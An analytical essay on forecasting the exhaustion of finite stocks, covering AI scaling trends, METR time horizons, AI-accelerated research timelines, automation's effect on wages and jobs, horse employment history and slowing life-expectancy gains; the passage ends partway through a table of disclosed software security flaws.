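The catch-up theory may still have been right that developers had used up most of the room for growth in reinforcement learning. If so, something else must have kept the trend going, and OpenAI's pretraining loss did begin to fall much faster in early 2026. The forecasters who predicted a slowdown would then have been right about reinforcement learning but wrong to assume that no other input would sustain the trend.

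Progress is also much less impressive on tasks that a computer can't check. METR's November tests included work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a stronger objection, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Extending METR's trend gives the best models on 1 September a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. The companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of this gap exists because the companies were using weaker models than the best available, but for the same models it is still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

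The size of the gap may be misleading because, as critics pointed out, some real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, no model can have an 80% time horizon. More important for forecasting, Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short record, but the slower growth raises the possibility that the fast trend describes only the kinds of task that developers can train on most easily.

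### Plateaus called too early

People have often announced the end of a trend too soon. Examples listed by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, include the solar power forecasts, the curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted to METR's time horizons, and United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly predicted that the decline would slow down, but it continued at the same rate.

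In all three cases the trend had a limit, just as a birth rate cannot fall below zero. But the forecasters had no good estimate of where the trend would stop. METR avoids fitting a logistic curve to its own data because early data are not enough to estimate the ceiling.

Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. He also describes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and the record has stood since 1976 because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster. Someone could have predicted this in 1976 by asking who would fund the next generation.

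The limits on AI spending and power resemble the airspeed case more than the other three, because forecasters can estimate them without fitting a curve to AI progress. Forecasters can still get the date wrong. In 2025, it was hard to foresee how much AI companies would be earning and borrowing a year later.

### Does a trend last as long again?

Alexander bases his default for unexplained trends, that they last about as long again, on a rule called Lindy's Law. The reasoning is that a person who comes across a trend at a random moment is equally likely to be at any point in its life. If it has lasted *a* years so far, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is

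**a/(a + t)**

which is exactly one half when t equals a. Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so in 2026 the rule gave it a median of seven more years. The chance that it would end within two years was 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The forecast is very imprecise, with a middle 50% range of 2.3 to 21 more years. It also depends on when the trend is taken to have begun. If it began in 2017, when Alexander says AI started improving dramatically, it has an 18% chance of ending within two years. If only the faster growth since 2024 is counted, the chance is 50%.

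Three trends give some idea of how well the rule works in practice. The last column shows the probability, under the rule, of a trend ending at least that soon (first row) or lasting at least that long (other two rows).

| Trend and date of forecast | Age | Median forecast | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oil output rising, 1956 | 97 years | 97 more | Ended after 14 | 13% |
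| US oil output falling, 1980 | 10 years | 10 more | Lasted 28 more | 26% |
| Fast growth of time horizons, January 2026 | 2 years | 2 more | No clear end after 10 months | 71% |

None of these outcomes is surprising enough to refute the rule, but Hubbert's 1956 estimate of the remaining oil gave a much better forecast than the rule did. The rule also applies to plateaus. When OpenAI's pretraining loss had been nearly flat for almost three years, the rule predicted almost three more flat years, but the loss began to fall rapidly within months.

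Testing the "as long again" rule on many more trends would not reveal much, because any trend that ends spends the first half of its life with more time ahead than behind, and the second half with less. At a random moment, the rule is therefore equally likely to predict too little remaining time or too much. But people tend to ask how long a trend will last when they notice that something is running short, which is more likely late in the trend's life.

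Alexander offers the rule only for people who reject detailed models of AI progress, and says that forecasters who use such models expect AI companies to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. Their forecast is a better guide to spending than the rule. Under the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 36% chance of ending within four years, but growth in computing is considerably more likely than that to end in that time because of the cost of chips and electricity. Growth in capabilities could continue for longer if research improves fast enough.

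### Can AI-run research replace growth in computing?

In the worked example, better methods add 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Once spending levels off, they would have to add 1.0 a year, two and a half times as much, to keep the trend going.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, thinks a speed-up on this scale has already begun. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is now twice as fast and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2^0.8.

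In the example, if the inputs add 1.7 factors a year and spending still accounts for 0.6 of that, methods account for 1.1. At that pace from the start, the inputs would add 8.5 factors in five years. Even if spending then stayed flat, methods alone would add the remaining 1.5 before the middle of year 7, so the limit on spending would hardly matter.

This assumes that better methods do not depend on more computing, which is doubtful because researchers need computing to test their ideas. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for larger gains, researchers would have to be about four times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

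Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about that size from Mythos in spring 2026. Todd was sceptical because a METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He thought the true figure was nearer 1.6. Either AI had become much more useful by October, or part of METR's acceleration came from something else, such as a one-off increase in model size.

AI systems that do research also run on chips. If the supply of computing stops growing, they have to share it with their experiments and with paying customers. Their research can get much more out of each chip, but improvements may get harder to find as the easier ones run out. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,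 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they relied less on time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November.

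After METR's report, all the forecasters involved in the November update expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Simple extrapolations of research ability, programmers' productivity and the share of Anthropic's research that AI does put the AI researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because that would mean AI's contribution had been growing more slowly than in most of the original runs.

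Limits on money and power that take effect around 2030 have little influence on a forecast for 2027, so assumptions about those limits do not explain why these methods agree. But most of the methods extend recent trends at a few companies, so they do not independently confirm one another. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and could not work out why their earlier model had failed.

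Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the most extreme possibility, in which each speed-up helps bring about the next. If the acceleration compounds this way, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, long before spending levels off. If progress instead settles at 1.7 times the old pace and the milestone needs more computing than companies can afford by 2030, the limits on computing will still matter, but developers will reach them with much better methods.

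## The tasks left to human workers

Machines have been taking over human work for two centuries, yet wages have risen because there were always other tasks that only people could do. The same process could lower wages once few such tasks remain. The economist Wassily Leontief made this argument in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) later reposted. When engines replaced muscle, the people who guided the engines became more valuable, and employers bid up their pay. Leontief expected computers to replace mental work as well, and thought market competition would then push wages down.

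The stock in this argument is the set of tasks that people still do because machines can't do them as cheaply. New tasks that require human workers replenish it.

### Why wages can rise until the last task

Suppose a product takes 100 tasks to make, and one worker can do all of them in a day. The product sells for 1, so a worker without machines earns 1 a day. Now let machines do a share β of the tasks, at a cost of c for a full day's worth. Each product then needs βc of spending on machines and 1 − β of a worker's day. If employers compete for workers until no profit is left, the two costs add up to the price:

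βc + (1 − β)w = 1

Solving for the wage w gives

**w = (1 − βc)/(1 − β)**

The table uses a machine cost of 0.1.

| Share of tasks done by machines (β) | Worker's days per product | Wage per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The formula no longer applies in the last row, because it would require dividing by zero. A worker can still do all 100 tasks in a day, but machines do the same work for 0.1, so no employer will pay the worker more than that.

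Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, develop a general model that contains this formula as a special case. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. In their model, full automation returns the wage to what it would be with no automation. The example gives the same result once prices adjust, because competition would cut the product's price to its new cost of 0.1, and a wage of 0.1 would still buy one unit. The wage's purchasing power falls from 90 units to 1, so workers lose everything they had gained from automation but are no poorer than they were before the first machine.

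The usual statistics would give little warning of this fall. Workers' share of the product's price is still 90% when machines do 99% of the tasks. Output per worker is also a poor guide, as Leontief showed with a telephone exchange that gradually replaces its 1,500 operators with automatic switchboards. The number of calls stays the same, so calls per operator keep rising until only one operator is left.

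### What the example assumes

The example needs all of these assumptions:

- Doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another.
- Workers can switch to any remaining task and do it equally well.
- Customers buy everything the workforce can produce, which is 100 times as much when β is 0.99.
- Machines cost 0.1 no matter how many of them firms use.
- Competition passes the savings on to workers and not to employers.
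- The list of tasks never changes, and machines eventually do all of them.

The assumption about customers is much harder to satisfy in a single occupation than in a whole economy. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that there may be fewer lawyers instead. Suppose machines take over 90% of legal work at a tenth of the cost and lawyers' pay stays the same. The price of legal services falls by 81%, but clients have to buy ten times as much to keep every lawyer employed. That could happen, especially if lawyers use the time they save to give better advice, as Gans thinks possible. According to Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, power looms made cloth so cheap that textile employment rose for decades, until people had enough cloth and further automation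 began to cut jobs.

Workers' ability to switch tasks matters just as much. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models people whose skills suit only some tasks. If better algorithms arrive when computing power is plentiful, a group's pay can drop suddenly when machines become able to do the last task its members can do. Other groups may be earning more than ever at that time because machines still can't do their tasks.

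A limited supply of machines can make wages fall earlier, while there are still tasks that only people can do. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital (machines and equipment) as labour, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before the share reaches 91%. By then the whole workforce is crowded into the few remaining tasks, while the machines are spread thinly over all the others. Some workers are then more useful doing tasks that machines could also do, and from that point they earn only what a machine would.

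Machines that are only slightly cheaper than people also raise wages only slightly. With a machine cost of 0.9, automating half the tasks raises the wage to 1.1 instead of 1.9. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue that such technologies can even reduce the demand for labour, because they displace many workers but save little money.

### A fixed number of tasks or a fixed share?

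Human tasks run out on a definite date if machines take over the same number every year, but never run out if machines take over the same share of the remaining tasks each year. The next table applies the wage formula with c = 0.1, starting from 100 human tasks with no new ones added.

| Year | Tasks left, 5 automated a year | Wage | Tasks left, 5% of the rest automated a year | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
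| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.9 | 60 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 25 | 3.7 | 46 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 5 | 18.1 | 38 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.1 | 36 | 2.6 |

In year 19, workers in the economy that is about to run out of tasks earn seven times as much as workers in the economy that never will. So rapidly rising wages are not evidence that plenty of human work remains.

Korinek and Suh link the two patterns to how complex human tasks can get. They assume that the maximum complexity of the tasks machines can do grows exponentially. If human tasks can be arbitrarily complex, some always remain, and machines can take over a steady share of them each year. If the brain's finite computing power limits their complexity, machines eventually reach that limit. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the model's output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise forever. When machines take over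 all the tasks at an even pace over 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines take over all the tasks in five years, wages collapse after about three.

Automating a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year can still make wages collapse if the share is large. With the parameter values Korinek and Suh use, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Above that rate, people cannot save and invest fast enough to build the machines, so wage growth slows. Above 18% a year, wages collapse, even though some tasks always remain for people. A burst of automation can also lower wages temporarily. In one simulation, they recover after about nine years, once the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

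Past automation looks more like a process that takes over a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The number of tasks automated each year fell by more than half over this period, but it stayed between 1.6% and 1.9% of the tasks still left to people. At that pace, it would take about 40 years to automate half of the remaining 19%.

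These estimates are rough. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated, and they call this measurement "heroic". Still, the estimates fit the pattern in which labour's share of income gives little warning that people are running out of tasks. People's share of tasks fell from 67% to 19%, while their share of income fell only from 65% to 58%.

### How weak links protect workers, and for how long

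Jones and Tonetti explain why the remaining tasks matter so much by comparing production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose machines could do half of the work people are paid for, roughly the part done at a computer, in unlimited quantities and at no cost. That work accounts for about a third of US output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that total output would rise by only 18%, because the economy would still need the tasks that produce the other two-thirds. Until machines can also do those tasks, the people who do them gain from the automation of other people's work.

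Coey (2026, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*) thinks this view of bottlenecks largely explains why economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do. The 18% figure does not settle that dispute, because it is calculated for a fixed list of automated tasks, and the dispute is about how fast that list will grow.

Economic data would not show for a long time whether machines will eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures based on the record of US private business. In one, machines never manage the last 3% of tasks. In another, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and in the third, machines eventually do everything. Income per person is almost the same in all three for 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but with 3% of tasks left to people it falls to the slow rate at which people themselves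 get more productive. Early data on a logistic curve similarly don't show where the curve will level off.

The 75 years depend on machines improving at their historical pace. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, the explosion in the full-automation future would come around 2060. Machines may improve even faster than that, because AI is speeding up AI research.

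### Do new tasks refill the stock?

New tasks would slow the decline in both columns of the table. Suppose two new human tasks appear every year. If machines take over five a year, the initial stock of 100 runs out after 33 years instead of 20. If machines take over 5% of what is left each year, the number of human tasks stops falling at 40, because 5% of 40 is two.

The new tasks add to the stock only if AI cannot already do them. If AI can do three-quarters of them from the start, the stock gains half a task a year. It then runs out after 22 years if AI takes over a fixed number of tasks each year, and settles at only 10 tasks if AI takes over a fixed share of those remaining.

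Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect and the creation of new human tasks the reinstatement effect. In their account, automation alone would have left people with a shrinking set of old jobs and a steadily falling share of income. But new technologies also created work for machinists, conductors, managers and later programmers, and factories and offices hired people who left the farms.

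Displacement and reinstatement were about equal in the United States from 1947 to 1987, according to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. Total wages per head grew by 2.5% a year in that period, but by only 1.33% a year from 1987 to 2017, and hardly at all after 2000. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slowdown to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred both effects from changes in each industry's labour share that other causes could not explain, rather than by counting tasks, so a mistake about those other causes would look like a change in tasks.

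Job titles provide a more direct count. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of occupations and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed.

These figures are good evidence that the list of jobs changes, but weaker evidence that the stock of human tasks does, because a job with a new title may not involve any new tasks. Korinek and Suh make this objection with the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It involves deciding what output is wanted, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do long before the job existed. On this view, new jobs only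 recombine a fixed set of basic mental operations. Jones and Tonetti also keep the set of tasks fixed, partly for simplicity. They treat a satellite-guided tractor as a new way of tilling the soil rather than a new task.

The disagreement is about what counts as a task in the stock. People create new tasks all the time if a task is something like "maintain a database", but they may never have created one if it is something like "compare two pieces of text". Both definitions can describe the past well, since earlier machines could perform only a few basic operations and new jobs nearly always needed others. But the definitions lead to different forecasts for an AI that can perform most basic operations. Such an AI could do many new jobs on the day they appeared, and the number of new job titles would keep rising without any more work for people.

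Attempts to name the tasks that machines will never master have held up poorly. Leontief named only creative imagination. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that people were still better than computers at coming up with useful new ideas in most fields. In 2026 AI found entirely new methods for some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Work that customers want a person to do may last longer. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. *If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed* adds the work of deciding what the economy should produce. It reports that US occupations with many management tasks gained 20 million jobs over two decades, compared with 5 million for all others. Most of that period came before capable AI, so these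 figures mainly show that people with computers needed more managers. Management work also seems to earn a larger wage premium in occupations more exposed to AI, although the single-year results are not statistically clear.

### What would people earn after full automation?

Restrepo argues that people would still earn wages, because computing power would still cost money. If the computing needed to do a nurse's work cost $50 a day, a hospital would pay a nurse up to $50 a day. Total output grows with computing power, but this cap on wages does not. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, even if nobody's pay goes down.

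Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which does not. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, but may leave some supplementary work to people because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. These jobs would not pay highly, because high enough wages would make it worth automating them too.

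Nobody knows how high the cap would be. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. By that measure they match between 1,000 and 100,000 people, so replacing a worker would be very expensive at first. But going by Todd's figures, the world's AI chips could already run about 100 million AI workers at the level of GPT-5.

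Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. He argues that any group of workers could cut itself off from the AI economy and go on producing as it always had. If they earned less in the AI economy than they would in this enclave, moving them to the enclave would increase the economy's output, so in a competitive market their wages would never fall that low.

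This seems to contradict the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. With their starting values, machines already do 61% of tasks and the wage is about 1.40. Full automation cuts the wage by 64%, to 0.50. The results differ because Restrepo's workers need only their own skills before AGI, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers already use machines. Full automation roughly triples what owners can earn from those machines, so workers in an enclave could no longer rent them at the old price. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production depends on other scarce resources, though he expects AGI to make many of them more plentiful. Hardly anyone today works without machines or land, so Korinek and Suh's comparison seems closer to the situation of actual workers, except those who own the machines they use.

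Workers do worse when production depends on a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals. When Korinek and Suh add one that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even if machines take over only a fixed share of the remaining tasks. Faster technological progress helps workers. In both models, AI that makes discoveries can raise the output of both people and machines, so wages can grow after full automation, although nearly all income still goes to the owners of the computers.

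### The horses that ran out of work

Leontief compared workers to horses, which had seemed indispensable until tractors replaced them. He was already discussing this replacement in testimony to Congress, published as *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (1979). Albrecht gives the US horse population as 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms, though this figure slightly exaggerates the fall because it leaves out horses elsewhere. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the decline from the peak at 70% by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

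For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created more work for horses than they destroyed. In early 1830, 29 horse-drawn coaches ran every day between Liverpool and Manchester, but three years after the railway opened only one was left. But the trains' goods and passengers had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Anyone extrapolating that trend in 1900 would have expected horses to still have work after the next machine arrived.

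The railway engine could replace horses only on rails. Motor vehicles and tractors became able to replace them almost everywhere, but this took decades. A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. Even in 1940, most US farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

People might not earn enough to live on even if, as economists often reply, comparative advantage guarantees everyone something useful to do. The essay on horses shows why being useful was not enough for horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse is still useful because using it to plough one acre frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse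 for a day, the farmer is better off without it.

Cheaper goods could help human workers. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but shelter, vets and the farmer's time did not get cheaper in the same way. AI might lower the cost of living much more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse. The essay's author concedes in the comments that this weakens the comparison between workers and horses.

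Horses also differ from workers because people breed them to meet demand. When demand for horses' work fell, owners bred fewer and the population shrank. People who lose their work stay in the economy, so a shortage of work would instead lower pay or raise unemployment.

Leontief's own forecast has not come true so far. In 1982 he predicted that labour would lose its place as the main factor of production, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). US unemployment was above 10% that year and seemed to be rising from one recession to the next, but it has mostly been much lower since. Labour still received 58% of income in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's figures.

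Brynjolfsson and McAfee point to differences unrelated to productivity. People can own machines, vote for policies that protect them, and revolt. These are good reasons to think people could keep an income without work, but not to think they will keep their jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee admit that ownership is very unequal, and cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth.

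They also argue that people want to deal with other people, and Albrecht develops this into a reply about spending. For the demand for labour to reach zero, no dollar spent could pay for human work at any point in the supply chain. When machines make something cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, and so far they have chosen things that take more human work. In 1929 most US consumer spending went on goods, but today about two-thirds goes on services, which pay out more of their revenue in wages. Albrecht also cites research attributing over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. If people want more services from other people as they get richer, AI that makes everyone richer should increase demand for those services.

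Leontief anticipated this shift into services and thought it had to slow once services made up 60, 70 or even 90% of output, since their share can't exceed 100%. The economist Philip Trammell, whom Albrecht quotes, adds that AI will keep inventing new things to buy. The original Coca-Cola once had half the soda market, and its share fell below 20% as other drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it best. Services provided by people could lose market share in the same way.

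Albrecht calculates that even if only 15% of spending goes to products and services that are at least 30% human labour, workers still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income. This is a fair reply to the claim that human labour will become worthless, but both percentages are assumptions and could turn out lower. If workers' share of income fell from 58% to 4.5%, output would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep total wages where they are.

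### Evidence from 2026

The range of paid work that AI can do grew very quickly in 2026. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A little over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

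Two scores are not enough to tell whether AI will keep gaining the same number of percentage points or keep eliminating the same share of its remaining failures. In the first case, it will manage every project in about 20 months, while in the second it will still fail on about 27% of projects by then. The index also covers only projects that a freelancer can do remotely, so it leaves out nursing, roofing and most other physical work. Even when AI can do a project, a paying customer also has to trust the result and find someone to hold responsible for it.

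White-collar employment has weakened in the United States. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies not hiring, and the study names AI as a possible cause.

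The figure of 1.5 million is itself an extrapolation, since it assumes that office jobs would otherwise have kept growing as they did before 2020. The decline also began when AI agents could do very little office work, so AI probably didn't cause all of it. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a trend, but it doesn't show what caused the decline either.

Call centres are a narrower test, because answering routine questions was one of the first jobs companies gave to chatbots. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) estimates that global employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries at about the time chatbots spread, but it is small for a job so exposed to AI, and it is not universal. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Philippine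 call centre and business services industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its trade association.

In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Many of them are now in jobs that AI is likely to reach next. This weakens the argument that other tasks will absorb displaced workers, which works best if they move to something machines can't do.

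In the remaining-task model, everyone has a job until very late, so unemployment can stay low while AI takes over more tasks. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The low rate is good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence about the future. The rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and doesn't show when workers move to worse-paid jobs.

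So far, AI may have created more jobs than employers say it has eliminated. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, while construction employment connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend. The layoff count leaves out people whom companies never hired, who accounted for most of the gap in the white-collar study. The construction jobs do refill the stock of work, but they last only as long as companies keep building data centres at this pace.

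## Comparing the cases and testing a forecast

The table compares the eight cases, including whether anyone could measure the stock without relying on the trend.

| Stock | Who draws on it | Refill | Size known independently? | What the trend showed beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable US oil | Oil companies | Almost none, but new techniques moved the boundary | Roughly: estimates differed fourfold | Rising output, falling discoveries | Peak in 1970, decline until 2008, then new records |
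| Northern cod | Fishing fleets | Breeding | Partly: surveys existed but had large errors | High catch rates until 1990 | Collapse, with the fishery closed from 1992 to 2024 |
| People who could still gain schooling or leave farms | Schools and employers | Population growth, immigration | Yes for schooling, poorly for surplus farm workers | Steady or rapid income growth | Singapore slowed; China grew faster than predicted |
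| Undiscovered ideas | Researchers | New questions and tools | No | Steady growth from ever more research | Less growth per researcher, for disputed reasons |
| Open mathematics problems | Mathematicians and AI | Newly posed problems | Only for published lists | Few famous problems solved | AI solved many in 2026, but most remain open |
| Public text for AI training | AI developers | New writing, at most 10% a year | Within about a factor of ten | Datasets growing 2.4-fold a year | No stall; pretraining improved faster in 2026 |
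| Room for AI computing to grow | AI companies | Economic growth, cheaper chips | Roughly, from world income and power supply | Three- to fourfold growth a year | Still growing; limit expected around 2030 |
| Tasks left to people | Employers that automate | New tasks | No | Rising wages, slowly falling labour share | Not exhausted so far |

Only the cod catch collapsed suddenly, because fleets could keep finding dense groups of fish while the total shrank. Decline was slow where each further unit took more effort, as with oil after 1970 and perhaps with research ideas. Stocks did not run out as predicted when people widened what counted as the stock or found a substitute, as AI developers did with text. The tasks left to people could still run out suddenly or gradually, depending on whether machines take over a fixed number each year or a fixed share of what is left. Four tests can help a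 forecaster judge which pattern to expect.

### Split the trend into its sources

Like US income growth, the long rise in life expectancy came partly from sources that must run out. Demographers can calculate how much each age group contributed to the rise.

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, tracked women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure. It rose in an almost perfectly straight line, by nearly three months a year, from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan. Experts repeatedly proposed limits to life expectancy, and those published from 1928 to 1990 were exceeded, on average, five years after publication. In 1928, for example, Louis Dublin estimated the lowest achievable death rate at each age and concluded that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years, a figure that non-Maori women in New Zealand had already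 passed in 1921.

But one source of these gains has a limit, because child deaths cannot fall below zero. If 10% of babies die in infancy and the rest live to 80 on average, preventing all of those deaths adds 8 years to life expectancy. Once only 0.4% die, preventing the remaining deaths adds about four months.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) used six methods to forecast the lifespans of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. For the later group, the forecast rise ranged from 0.22 to 0.29 years.

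The next table splits Switzerland's gains by age, in years of life per year of birth. The last column shows the gains if future death rates fall twice as fast as forecast.

| Age | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 | With faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
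| Total | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Children under five account for 54% of the slowdown. This part is observed, since everyone in the study had already reached 20. To restore the old pace on their own, people over 60 would have to contribute 0.41 years, more than four times their forecast contribution.

The rest of the slowdown is less certain. When Andrade and colleagues tested their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are known, some methods underestimated how long they lived. For the leading country, the errors were 13% to 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, depending on the method. Such errors could therefore explain much of the slowdown under the worst method, but no method's errors were large enough to explain all of it.

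Oeppen and Vaupel reasonably reply that the sources of progress had changed before. Most gains before 1950 came from lower death rates among younger people, and later gains came from lower death rates among people over 65, yet record life expectancy kept rising. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* counters that the straight line hides periods of faster and slower progress. Gains from treating heart disease came more slowly than earlier gains from fighting infections.

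The two measures also respond differently to medical progress. Oeppen and Vaupel combined the death rates of all ages in a single year, so better care for 80-year-olds raises their figure immediately. Andrade and colleagues followed people by year of birth, so the same improvement counts only for those who live to benefit from it. Both papers could therefore be right for a while. Splitting the trend shows that saving children cannot produce another gain like that of the twentieth century, but it doesn't show how long doctors can keep old people alive. Dublin mistakenly treated a judgement about future medicine as being as certain as the limit on child deaths.

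### Track the effort and grade behind each find

The number of finds can rise while a stock runs down if people search harder or accept worse finds. Software security flaws are a useful test because AI suddenly made searching for them much cheaper. *How much has discovery accelerated?* gives the number of publicly disclosed flaws in three widely used programs.

| Program | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly rate, compared with 2025 |
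|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 3 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |

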